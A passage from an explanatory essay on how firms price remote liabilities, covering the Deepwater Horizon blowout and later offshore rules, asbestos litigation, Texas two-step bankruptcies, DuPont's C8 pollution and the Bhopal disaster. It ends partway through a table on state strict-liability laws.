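Investigators disagreed about how far money was the motive. Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions* quotes a letter in which a congressional committee concluded that BP had apparently made several dangerous decisions "for economic reasons". The Commission wrote that it could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option to save money. Guide's worry about the collars was about safety, and more centralizers might not have saved the well. Hindsight also makes the list look worse than it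 might have at the time, since crews on other wells have presumably taken some of the same shortcuts without a blowout.

BP's procedures explain much of this. BP carefully reviewed a well's initial design but usually did not give the same review to changes in drilling procedures in the final weeks. The plan for sealing Macondo changed repeatedly in the last eight days. When BP asked the federal regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, for permission to set the second plug unusually deep, an official agreed in less than 90 minutes. Transocean had written up the lessons of its North Sea near-miss, but the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* never received them. Even if BP's directors had priced a blowout correctly, nothing required the people making these choices to use that price.

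### What BP had said about a blowout

BP had considered a blowout larger than the one it suffered. Its regional response plan included a scenario in which an exploratory well released up to 250,000 barrels a day, as Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) noted. For Macondo, BP told the regulator that it could handle a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, The New York Times (2010) reported. The actual flow was between 53,000 and 62,000 barrels a day.

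BP misjudged how likely a blowout was and how well it could respond. In its plan for the well, BP repeatedly called a spill unlikely, according to Associated Press' *Document* (2010). It also wrote that "no significant adverse impacts are expected", given the 48 miles to shore and its ability to respond, as quoted in Newser's *BP Deemed Spill Unlikely, Didn't Prepare*. Because of a 2008 rule change, BP did not have to file a scenario for a blowout at the well, according to another Associated Press report (2010).

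A company has reasons to reassure its regulator, so these filings are weak evidence of what BP's managers believed. Spending is better evidence. In its recommendations, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the response capacity described in the industry's plans did not exist, and that the major oil companies had spent very little on research into spill response. After the blowout, companies and inventors came up with several promising methods fairly quickly, which suggests that the difficulty of the problem did not cause the earlier lack of progress.

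The industry defended its view of the odds even after the blowout. KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) reported that Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, called the accident an exception after 65 years and more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf. But even at odds of 1 in 42,000, avoiding a $41bn loss is worth about $1m per well. The odds at Macondo were surely worse, since most of those wells were in shallower water and at lower pressure. Federal regulators had counted 39 blowouts in US offshore waters between 1992 and 2006, and cementing problems had contributed to 18 of them. Most did little damage, but they were a warning about a difficult cement job a mile under water.

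BP's history may have encouraged complacency. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in 2000, a gas leak on a North Sea platform in 2003, an explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, and a large pipeline leak in Alaska in 2006. BP paid a fine of $290,000 for the North Sea leak and more than $20m in fines and restitution for the Alaska leak, which hardly mattered to a company of its size. It also reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. After Texas City, federal investigators had warned that BP measured and rewarded preventing personal injuries rather than preventing explosions.

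Macondo is only one accident, and even a firm taking the right amount of care will sometimes be unlucky. But the skipped precautions were cheap compared with the loss, and BP had no way to avoid paying for it. Limited assets therefore explain little of what BP did, and much less than misjudged odds and a failure to connect the company's exposure to decisions on the rig.

### What changed afterwards

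In July 2010, a few days after BP capped the leaking well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would spend $1bn on equipment to cap a deepwater blowout and collect the oil. They formed the Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and a second group of operators arranged access to similar equipment through the contractor Helix.

Building the system looks like a response to liability, but for the industry as a whole it would have been worth the cost years earlier. One $41bn spill in 65 years averages about $630m a year across the Gulf, so equipment that halved the cost of such a spill would have been worth about $315m a year. At a 7% cost of capital, $1bn of equipment costs $70m a year before running costs. But a company that drilled a tenth of the wells would have gained only about $32m a year by building the system alone. The companies needed to share the cost,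 which they did not do until 2010.

They also needed permission to drill. The government had imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling, and before granting new permits it required operators to show that they had access to containment equipment. From June 2010, operators had to describe a possible blowout at the proposed well, according to a BOEM presentation. Even a company that doubted there would be another Macondo had to prepare for one if it wanted to drill in deep water.

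In October 2010 the government also required every offshore operator to adopt a safety management system, a set of written procedures for finding hazards and controlling changes like the last-minute decisions at Macondo. The American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 to help companies audit these systems and share lessons. The Commission had wanted an industry safety body independent of the oil lobby, which the Center was not. In 2016 regulators issued a well control rule with stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to shut a well in an emergency. The first Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

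The government also broke up the Minerals Management Service, so that the people who leased the seabed no longer enforced safety. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the two offshore bureaus again. Critics said that this reversed key reforms made after the disaster, as Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported. In August the department proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling off Arctic Alaska, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. Companies could do without a standby rig for drilling a relief well, Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026) reported. (A relief well is a second well that reaches the first one underground and plugs it, which is how BP finally sealed Macondo.)

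### Has drilling become safer?

No spill on that scale has happened in US waters since, but that is weak evidence that drilling became safer. If the underlying rate was one such spill every 65 years, the chance of seeing none in the following 16 years was 78% with no improvement, and would have been 88% if the reforms had halved the risk. Smaller incidents are more numerous, but the moratorium and later swings in the oil price changed how much companies drilled and where, so comparing raw counts from before and after 2010 is a poor way to judge whether each well became safer.

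It is even harder to separate the effects of liability from those of regulation. Congress never raised the damages cap, so an increase in legal liability cannot explain what companies did after 2010. But they may have responded to BP's bill, which corrected their estimate of what a blowout could cost, or to regulators, who controlled their permits. The timing of the containment system fits both explanations. The Commission studied the industry's conduct before the spill and concluded that companies would not reduce the risk enough without effective government oversight. That seems right, since the richest firms had faced liability for years without building containment equipment.

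### The fight over the cap

The House of Representatives voted in July 2010 to abolish the cap on damages, but the Senate never passed the change. Smaller oil companies, known as independents, argued that they could not insure themselves against unlimited damages and would have to leave the Gulf to the majors. Insurers did in fact offer nothing close to the scale of BP's bill, while the majors could pay large claims themselves and had less need of the cap. But a company that can operate only because the law limits what it pays for its accidents is in much the same position as the small Texas drillers who left when the state made them post bonds.

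Without new legislation, the government could raise the limit only in line with inflation.

| Limit on damages per spill | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| $75m | 1990 |
| $133.65m | January 2015 |
| $137.66m | After an adjustment for inflation between 2013 and 2016 |
| $167.8m | May 2023 |

BOEM (2014) first raised the limit, and BOEM (2023) set the latest figure, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. Adjusted for inflation, the limit is therefore about where Congress set it in 1990. It equals 0.4% of BP's 2011 estimate of its costs from the blowout, although that estimate also included cleanup and penalties, which the limit does not cover.

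### Who pays to remove the old platforms?

Independents and majors have fought harder over decommissioning, a more predictable cost. Operators must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. If the current owner of a lease cannot pay, the government can pursue previous owners, often majors that sold ageing fields to smaller firms.

In 2024 the Interior Department issued a rule requiring about $6.9bn in new financial assurance, mostly bonds. Current owners could no longer avoid posting it by citing a previous owner's financial strength. Some majors supported the rule, according to *Interior proposes rolling back bonding requirements for offshore oil and gas* (Bikales, 2026), which makes sense because a bond from the buyer makes the seller less likely to have to pay. Independents object that the majors could have demanded security when they sold (IPAA, *Coalition Offshore Financial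 Assurance Comment Letter*, 2026). Many chose a higher price instead, and the independents argue that the rule rewrites those bargains in the majors' favour.

The complaint about who should pay is fair, and taxpayers are safer when a solvent major oil company is liable for a lease's decommissioning costs. But delays are already widespread. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

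In March 2026 the government proposed to let regulators count previous owners' financial strength again, and to lower the credit rating that exempts a company from posting extra security. The Interior Department (2026) estimated that the change would save the industry $484m a year, and that small businesses would have borne about $6bn of the $6.9bn in required security. The yearly saving is about 7% of the security, well above the 1 to 2.5% that insurers usually charged Texas drillers for their bonds. The comment period closed on May 15, 2026 (BOEM, 2026).

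Buyers sometimes post security for decommissioning as part of a sale. Talos Energy posted about $195.5m when it bought deepwater assets from Shell for $420m in September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Talos closes $420M Shell deepwater asset acquisition in Gulf of America* (2026). It used bonds, but half of the security must be in cash from the end of 2032. The security is nearly half the purchase price, so the companies are treating decommissioning as a real cost. But decommissioning is a cost they know will come, whereas a blowout may never happen. Federal law never requires an offshore operator to show that it could pay more than $150m in damages from a blowout, which is less than a four-hundredth of what Macondo cost BP.

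## How did firms treat harms that would reach court decades later?

The source of the oil in the Gulf was soon known, and BP began paying claimants within weeks. Other harms reach court much later, because a disease may take decades to appear and its victims must then prove what caused it. Many of the firms that caused such harms were large and solvent at the time, so limited assets explain little about their early decisions. Their histories show how much delay and weak proof affect a firm's decisions even when it has the money to pay.

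### What asbestos manufacturers knew

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used for insulation and fireproofing for much of the 20th century. Inhaled fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a quickly fatal cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. Diagnosis usually comes 20 to 40 years after exposure, according to White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*. She cites a study of 370 insulation workers who were union members in 1942. Of these, 113 died between 1963 and 1968, compared with the roughly 60 deaths that would have been normal.

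The manufacturers learned of the danger long before those deaths. Doctors described asbestosis in the 1920s, and the British government began to regulate asbestos workplaces in 1931. During the 1930s the main US producers commissioned research that confirmed the hazard, then kept the results secret. In 1935 a trade magazine wanted to cover asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," and the lawyer agreed. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the letters in the 1970s.

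Safer substitutes for many uses of asbestos were already known in the 1930s. Yet US asbestos consumption rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to 700,000 in 1951, and peaked at 750,000 in 1974. Johns-Manville gave its workers medical examinations but did not tell those with asbestosis that they had the disease, which kept compensation claims down.

### Why claims thirty years away weighed little

A manager who sold insulation in 1950 could expect the resulting lawsuits in about 1980. If the firm discounted at 7% a year, a dollar of damages due in thirty years was equivalent to a cost of 13 cents in 1950.

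It also had good reason to think most victims would never collect. Workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme that usually paid little for asbestos disease, barred employees from suing their own employer. In some states the deadline for a compensation claim ran from the date of exposure, so it could pass before the worker fell ill. Workers at other firms, such as shipyards, could sue asbestos manufacturers, but until the 1960s they had to prove negligence, and the manufacturers held much of the evidence.

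The table gives the share of harm priced, q × d, for a firm that can pay in full and discounts at 7%.

| Chance that victims win | Payment after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 46% | 12% |
| 50% | 47% | 25% | 7% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1.3% |

If a manufacturer in 1950 thought that victims had a 10% chance of winning, a sale that would eventually do $1,000 of harm added only $13 to its expected costs, assuming damages were paid thirty years later and discounted at 7% a year. A firm that expected damages to keep pace with inflation should have used a lower rate. At 3%, the cost would have been $41, and the low chance of losing would have reduced it more than the delay did.

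The manufacturers may never have made such a calculation. But hiding their research made it harder for victims to win in court, and the long latency of the diseases gave the manufacturers decades to hide it, an opportunity that an oil company doesn't have after a blowout.

### Borel and the bankruptcies

In the 1960s, independent researchers published strong evidence linking asbestos to disease. Courts were also becoming more willing to hold manufacturers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, or for failing to warn users. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, sued several manufacturers in 1969 and died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the jury's award against them. It ruled that a manufacturer must keep up with expert knowledge of its product's dangers and warn the people who use it.

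Users of asbestos products filed another 25,000 lawsuits in the following decade. As lawyers uncovered the old research, juries often added punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant, to the victim's compensation. Manufacturers had become much more likely to lose lawsuits over products they had sold decades earlier and could no longer make safer.

In August 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy, although it was worth about $1.1bn on paper and could still pay its bills. It expected asbestos claims to cost about $2bn. The filing halted the lawsuits while the company kept operating. The eventual plan created a trust to pay victims and gave it most of the company's shares. Shareholders lost heavily, but many had bought their shares long after the sales that did the harm. The trust still had far too little money. At one point it paid only 5% of each claim's value, to leave something for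 future victims, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*.

In *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (2005), a study for the RAND Corporation, Carroll, Hensler and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people in the US had filed asbestos claims, and at least 8,400 defendants and insurers had paid $70bn. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to lawyers on both sides, according to Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005). RAND counted at least 73 bankruptcies through mid-2004, according to Insurance Journal (2005), while White counted 85. The counts may differ because RAND included only companies that had faced a substantial number of claims.

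Each bankruptcy led lawyers to look for other defendants, often with a weaker connection to asbestos. They sued Sears for selling products that contained it, and the baby-food company Gerber for owning factories that contained it. White cites estimates that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of claimants had no impairment, and the voting rules for asbestos bankruptcies favoured them over people with serious diseases. The amount a firm eventually paid therefore depended only loosely on the harm it had done, which gives firms another reason to think that extra care today will save them little in court.

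The lawsuits do seem to have helped drive asbestos out of the US market, where consumption fell to about 25,000 tonnes by 1994. White gives them more credit than she gives regulators, who did little for the rest of the 1970s, although she acknowledges that *Borel* came soon after the first federal limits on workplace exposure. In Europe, where few victims won compensation, consumption fell more slowly until governments began to ban asbestos in the 1990s. (Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.)

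The simple formula does not easily explain the speed of the American decline, because a sale in 1975 was still about thirty years away from court. Even if the chance of losing rose from 10% to 90%, the share of harm priced would have risen to only 12%. Managers who were already paying for sales made in the 1940s may have found it easier to imagine paying for new ones. Customers also learned from the lawsuits how dangerous asbestos was, and they could stop buying it immediately.

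### Moving assets out of reach

Long latency also gives a firm time to prepare for claims it foresees. In *Corporate Strategic Reaction to Mass Tort* (1986), the law professor Mark Roe described how such a firm is tempted to pay out its assets to shareholders, or redirect them, before victims can claim them.

A firm worth $1bn that expects $3bn of claims in fifteen years could pay its shareholders an extra $50m a year until then, leaving them with $750m that would otherwise go to the claimants. Courts can reverse payments that leave a firm unable to meet its debts, but creditors generally have only a few years to challenge them, and a worker whose cancer will not appear for about two decades has no reason to do so in that time.

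Cape Industries, a British company that mined asbestos in South Africa, protected itself by changing its structure. It had sold asbestos in the US through an Illinois subsidiary, and in 1974 workers from a Texas factory began to sue. Cape helped pay to settle the first claims. In 1978 it closed the subsidiary and arranged for other companies to carry on the trade, and when more workers sued, it did not appear in court. The Texas court awarded about 200 plaintiffs some $15.7m, but Cape no longer had assets in the US for them to seize.

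The plaintiffs then asked the English courts to enforce the award. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal refused, and held that a group of companies may structure itself so that future liabilities fall on a subsidiary. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2007), a business history of the case, presents it as an example of how limited liability can do serious injustice to the victims of multinational companies. But in 2012 the same court held Cape liable to a former employee of a British subsidiary, because Cape itself had taken on responsibility for health and safety there. The US Supreme Court had similarly held in *Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable for a facility it runs itself.

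### The Texas two-step

Some US companies have tried to get the benefits of bankruptcy without going bankrupt themselves. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose how to divide its assets and debts. In a "Texas two-step", one of the resulting companies takes the business and the other takes the lawsuits, usually with a promise of money from the first. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which suspends the lawsuits. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, did this with its asbestos claims in 2017. Bestwall, the company it created to hold the claims, was still in bankruptcy eight years later.

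Johnson & Johnson tried the same method in 2021. Tens of thousands of people alleged that its talcum powder had given them cancer, in many cases because the talc contained asbestos. The company denied this. It moved the claims into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy with a promise of up to $61.5bn in funding. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed, because a company with access to that much money was not in financial distress. Under that ruling, a subsidiary doesn't qualify for bankruptcy if its solvent parent promises it enough money, but a parent that promises too little seems to be cheating its creditors.

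LTL filed again in April 2023 with less funding, and a judge dismissed that case too. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan could not extinguish claims against people or companies outside the bankruptcy without the claimants' consent. Johnson & Johnson made a third attempt through another subsidiary, Red River Talc, which offered a settlement of about $9bn. A judge rejected it in 2025 after finding problems with the vote and the legal releases. The company did not appeal and went back to fighting the lawsuits in court.

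In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5bn to settle the remaining ovarian-cancer claims if at least 95% of claimants take part (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). It expected to pay up to $3bn in 2027 and nothing more until 2028. The total could rise, depending on how many people join (Knauth, 2026, *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation*). The company had already settled about 95% of the mesothelioma lawsuits, but the offer does not cover the rest, so it does not end the talc litigation. A Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9m in one mesothelioma case (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*).

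The new offer is much smaller than the one the bankruptcy judge rejected. A week before the new offer, a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs to show why their claims should not be dismissed, because their witnesses could not directly link the powder to cancer. If that order led the company to offer less, the weakness of the plaintiffs' evidence saved it more money than three bankruptcies did.

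Johnson & Johnson could always have paid, so it had little to gain from hiding assets. Bankruptcy offered it a way to pause the lawsuits and settle with everyone at once, including people who had not yet fallen ill. In the formula, a rich company uses the two-step mainly to lower q and d, whereas Cape's structure lowered A, the assets victims could reach.

### What companies do when a chemical turns out to cause cancer

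Unlike the firms in these cases, most firms that face a remote liability never become famous for it. The firms that Gormley and Matsa found buying large, unrelated businesses were more ordinary. The report of a new carcinogen can raise a firm's future liability years before any worker sues, so researchers can see how managers respond to the risk alone. Gormley and Matsa studied 121 chemicals identified as carcinogens between 1980 and 2006. They followed 2,209 firms whose industries had exposed workers to one of these chemicals, and compared them with similar firms in other industries.

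| Outcome | Exposed firms compared with others |
|---|---|
| Size, within a few years | About 10% larger |
| Size, among firms at high risk of bankruptcy | 38 to 48% larger |
| Number of acquisitions in the industry | 6% more |
| Premium paid over the target's market price | 13.7 percentage points higher |
| Buyer's share-price return when it announced the deal | 1.3 percentage points lower |

Firms at low risk of bankruptcy did not grow. The firms that grew paid for it mainly by issuing shares rather than borrowing. Share prices suggest that investors thought much of the spending was wasteful. Chief executives who expanded their firms a lot were less likely to lose their jobs later.

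Where shareholders had more control over managers, the exposed firms paid out more money to shareholders instead of growing, as Roe's account predicts. Unlike an acquisition, a payout leaves victims with less to collect.

The study also suggests that managers respond to distant liabilities. Within a few years, they bought unrelated businesses because of lawsuits that might not arrive for decades, if at all. They did this to protect the firm's survival, and these purchases did nothing to make workplaces safer. Managers can therefore react strongly to a tail liability without spending more on preventing the harm.

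### Was DuPont's pollution a rational bet?

For decades DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it. C8 does not break down in the environment, and it accumulates in human blood. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew. By 1981 DuPont had found C8 in the umbilical-cord blood of its workers' babies, and two of the seven babies it monitored had birth defects. In 1984 it found C8 in the local tap water.

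In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or continue as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to continue as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales compared the costs of these options in 1984 dollars.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
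| DuPont's profits from using C8 | About $1.1bn |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents | At least $369m |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8m |
| Legal penalties that DuPont paid up to 2017 | About $100m |

The incinerator was clearly worth buying from society's point of view, because it cost far less than the harm from polluting. But at a cost of about $19m, against a penalty of $100m if DuPont was caught, it was worth buying for shareholders only if the chance of being caught was at least 19%. If the executives put the chance at 10%, the expected penalty was $10m, or less than 3% of the harm. Shapira and Zingales argue that the true chance was probably below 19%, and that polluting may have been the best choice for shareholders.

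DuPont's penalties totalled more than $1.1bn before adjusting for inflation. Shapira and Zingales discounted them to 1984 at 9.8% a year, reflecting the high interest rates of the time. At that rate, the $670m that DuPont agreed in 2017 to pay about 3,500 residents was worth only about $31m in 1984. A smaller settlement in 2005, worth about $457m including a health study and medical monitoring, was worth roughly twice as much in 1984 terms.

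Their estimate of the odds is low because DuPont was caught through an unlikely series of events. A farmer whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. That lawyer obtained candid emails that DuPont staff had not expected anyone else to read. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then used their clients' settlement money to fund a large study of the residents' health, which linked C8 to six diseases. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

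This reasoning makes the odds look too low. Almost any sequence of events looks improbable in hindsight, and the executives had to worry about every way of being caught. If there were four independent routes with a 6% chance each, the total chance of being caught would be about 23%, which is enough to justify the incinerator. A whistleblower might have been one such route. An employee at 3M, which supplied the chemical, reported concerns to regulators, which led 3M to announce publicly that it would phase the chemical out.

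The threshold also depends on how long the incinerator runs and on interest rates and inflation. The $18.8m cost is for an incinerator that runs forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8, it would have cost about $15m and the threshold would have been about 15%. With interest rates of 5% and inflation of 2%, the threshold would fall to about 7%. A firm deciding today, at lower rates than in 1984, would therefore have more reason to buy the incinerator.

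After 2017, DuPont agreed to two more large settlements with Chemours and Corteva, two companies spun out of it. In 2023 the three companies agreed to pay US water systems $1.185bn over C8 and related chemicals, and in 2025 they agreed to pay New Jersey $875m over 25 years. Most of this money has little to do with the 1984 decision, because it covers pollution from many places. Even if all of it resulted from that decision, it would add only about $50m to the penalties in 1984 dollars and lower the original threshold from 19% to about 13%. Payments that far in the future could hardly have changed the decision, which supports what Shapira and Zingales say about delay.

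Shapira and Zingales are less convincing about what the executives were thinking. To show that DuPont foresaw large penalties, they cite an internal description of C8 as the company's "number one legal issue". But they date it to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another, and only the earlier date could help explain a decision made in 1984. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo omitted key facts. If the executives believed it anyway, they misjudged the danger, and their choice was a profitable mistake rather than a calculated bet.

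DuPont's later conduct looks more deliberate. A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about C8. When DuPont scientists asked in 1991 for money to study C8's health effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A firm that investigates a slow-acting hazard may produce evidence for people who later sue it, so liability can discourage the research the firm needs to decide how much care to take.

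In July 2015, about three months before DuPont lost the first trial over residents' illnesses, it turned its performance-chemicals business into a separate company, Chemours. Chemours took on the C8 liabilities and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9bn. The split closely fits Roe's prediction, although Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for it. It only partly protected DuPont, which paid half of the 2017 settlement. In 2019 Chemours sued DuPont for understating the liabilities that came with the business. In 2021 Chemours, DuPont and Corteva agreed to share up to $4bn of future costs from C8 and related chemicals, with Chemours paying half.

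## What changed in the chemical industry after Bhopal?

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a plant in Bhopal, a city in central India. The gas reached more than half a million people and killed thousands within days. Everyone knew which plant was responsible, whereas the people living near DuPont's plant needed decades to prove what C8 had done to them.

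The plant belonged to Union Carbide India. The US company Union Carbide owned just over half of Union Carbide India, and the Indian government owned 22%, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. At first the plant only mixed pesticides from imported ingredients. Competition later led the company to make the ingredients there too, on a site meant for light industry. The business lost money, and managers cut staff, training, maintenance and the refrigeration of the methyl isocyanate. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese companies would not keep the chemical in large tanks, so a safer method was already known.

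Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. Published figures range from 2,259, the official count of immediate deaths, to 30,000, in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The later deaths are especially hard to count because many survivors fled the city and doctors did not follow the rest systematically.

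### How Union Carbide could afford the bill

American lawyers soon filed lawsuits in the US, where juries award far more for a death than Indian courts do. In 1985 the Indian government made itself the sole representative of the victims and sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that Indian courts could not handle such a case. Union Carbide replied that they could. It also said that its subsidiary had run the plant independently, a defence that is easier to make when layers of companies separate a parent from its plants.

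In 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India, ruling that Indian courts were better placed to hear it. An appeals court agreed in 1987. India claimed $3.3bn, but in February 1989, before any trial, the two sides settled for $470m with the approval of India's Supreme Court.

The Indian government later put the number of injuries at 558,125, so the settlement came to about $840 per injury, even if none of it compensated for deaths. If a US court had awarded $500,000 for each of 15,000 deaths, the deaths alone would have cost $7.5bn. Union Carbide had about $10bn of assets in 1984 and paid less than 5% of that, so limited assets did not hold the payment down. The formula for the share of harm priced assumes that a court values the harm at its full cost, but here the country where the case was heard mattered more than the firm's wealth. A company that foresaw this would have had less reason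 to spend money on safety in India than in West Virginia, where Union Carbide ran a similar plant.

Investors at first feared a worse outcome than Union Carbide eventually faced. The company lost roughly a quarter of its market value, or about $1bn, in the days after the leak. Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman found that the shares began to recover within 90 trading days, largely because the company had become cheap enough to attract a buyer. The shares rose by about 7% on news of the settlement. Salinger (1992) showed that the usual method of estimating such losses over longer periods misstates them when a firm pays dividends during that time.

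GAF, a smaller chemical company, launched a hostile bid for Union Carbide in 1985. Union Carbide fought it off by borrowing heavily to buy back more than half of its own shares. It then sold its consumer brands, including Eveready batteries, and passed much of the money to shareholders. Mark Roe's account of mass torts predicts payouts like these, although the takeover bid is enough to explain them. Whatever the motive, the payouts put the victims' compensation at risk. In 1986 an Indian court barred Union Carbide from disposing of assets, and lifted the order only when the company promised to keep $3bn available.

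Other chemical companies' shares fell too, but *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that the losses were economically small and that later gains completely offset them. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found smaller losses at firms that had already told shareholders more about their environmental record. Perhaps investors thought these firms were better prepared for the regulation that would follow. Investors do not seem to have revised their view of what a disaster could cost the rest of the industry, and the settlement gave them little reason to.

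### Smaller tanks and new laws

After Bhopal, DuPont changed one of its processes to use up methyl isocyanate almost as soon as it was made, which is safer than storing it. Union Carbide and others also reduced their stocks of toxic intermediates, the chemicals that a plant makes only to turn them into something else. Smaller stocks reduce the size of the largest possible accident (L in the formula) as well as its probability. Unlike a judgment-proof firm, these companies were large enough to gain from that reduction, and holding less stock can also save money.

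The change was far from universal. The West Virginia plant kept storing methyl isocyanate in bulk under later owners. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris towards a tank of the chemical. Bayer, which then owned the plant, announced in 2009 that it would cut the stock by 80%, and gave up the chemical in 2011, more than 26 years after Bhopal.

Congress responded sooner, with a 1986 law that made companies help local officials plan for chemical emergencies and tell the public which chemicals they used. *Learning from the past to plan for the future* describes the law as partly a response to Bhopal. It also created the annual reports of toxic releases that Akey and Appel later used to study *Bestfoods*. A 1990 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for preventing accidents, which became the Risk Management Program. That law also set up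 the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone.

### Responsible Care

The industry also tried to regulate itself. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a leak at one firm could bring regulation on all of them. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

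Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Managers had to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and talk to neighbours (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). They did not have to install any particular technology or reach any particular level of safety. Each company graded its own progress. One of the trade association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for failing.

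King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's toxic releases, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

Members of the programme were dirtier than other firms to begin with, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler comparisons, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, which removes any fixed difference between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. This second test relied on little data, because few firms joined or left the programme during the period. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but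 improvement sped up after 1990 only among firms outside the programme.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let a firm join, enjoy the better reputation and do little. They also suggest that membership helped protect firms from liability, because after an accident a firm could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. If so, joining reduced victims' chance of winning a lawsuit without making an accident less likely. This would help explain why dirtier firms were keener to join, though they also had more to learn from the programme.

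Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. More importantly for tail liability, King and Lenox measured routine pollution, because accidents were too rare to judge any one firm by. A programme that does badly on pollution can still do well on accidents. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. The accident result favours the programme, but firms chose whether to join, and no statistical correction for that choice is fully convincing.

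In 2002 an industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that Responsible Care had changed, with a modern management system replacing the old codes and a new security programme requiring outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He argues that self-regulation works when someone outside the industry checks compliance and can punish failure, as the nuclear regulator could when reactor operators inspected one another.

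### Strict liability for toxic spills

While the industry was writing codes, the states were changing their liability laws. Many have their own versions of Superfund, for toxic sites that the federal programme does not cover. The number of states that held polluters strictly liable under these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. The others required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used this difference to test whether strict liability made chemical spills less harmful, measured by the number of people injured, but the answer depended on the method.

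| Comparison | Injuries from spills under strict liability |
|---|---|
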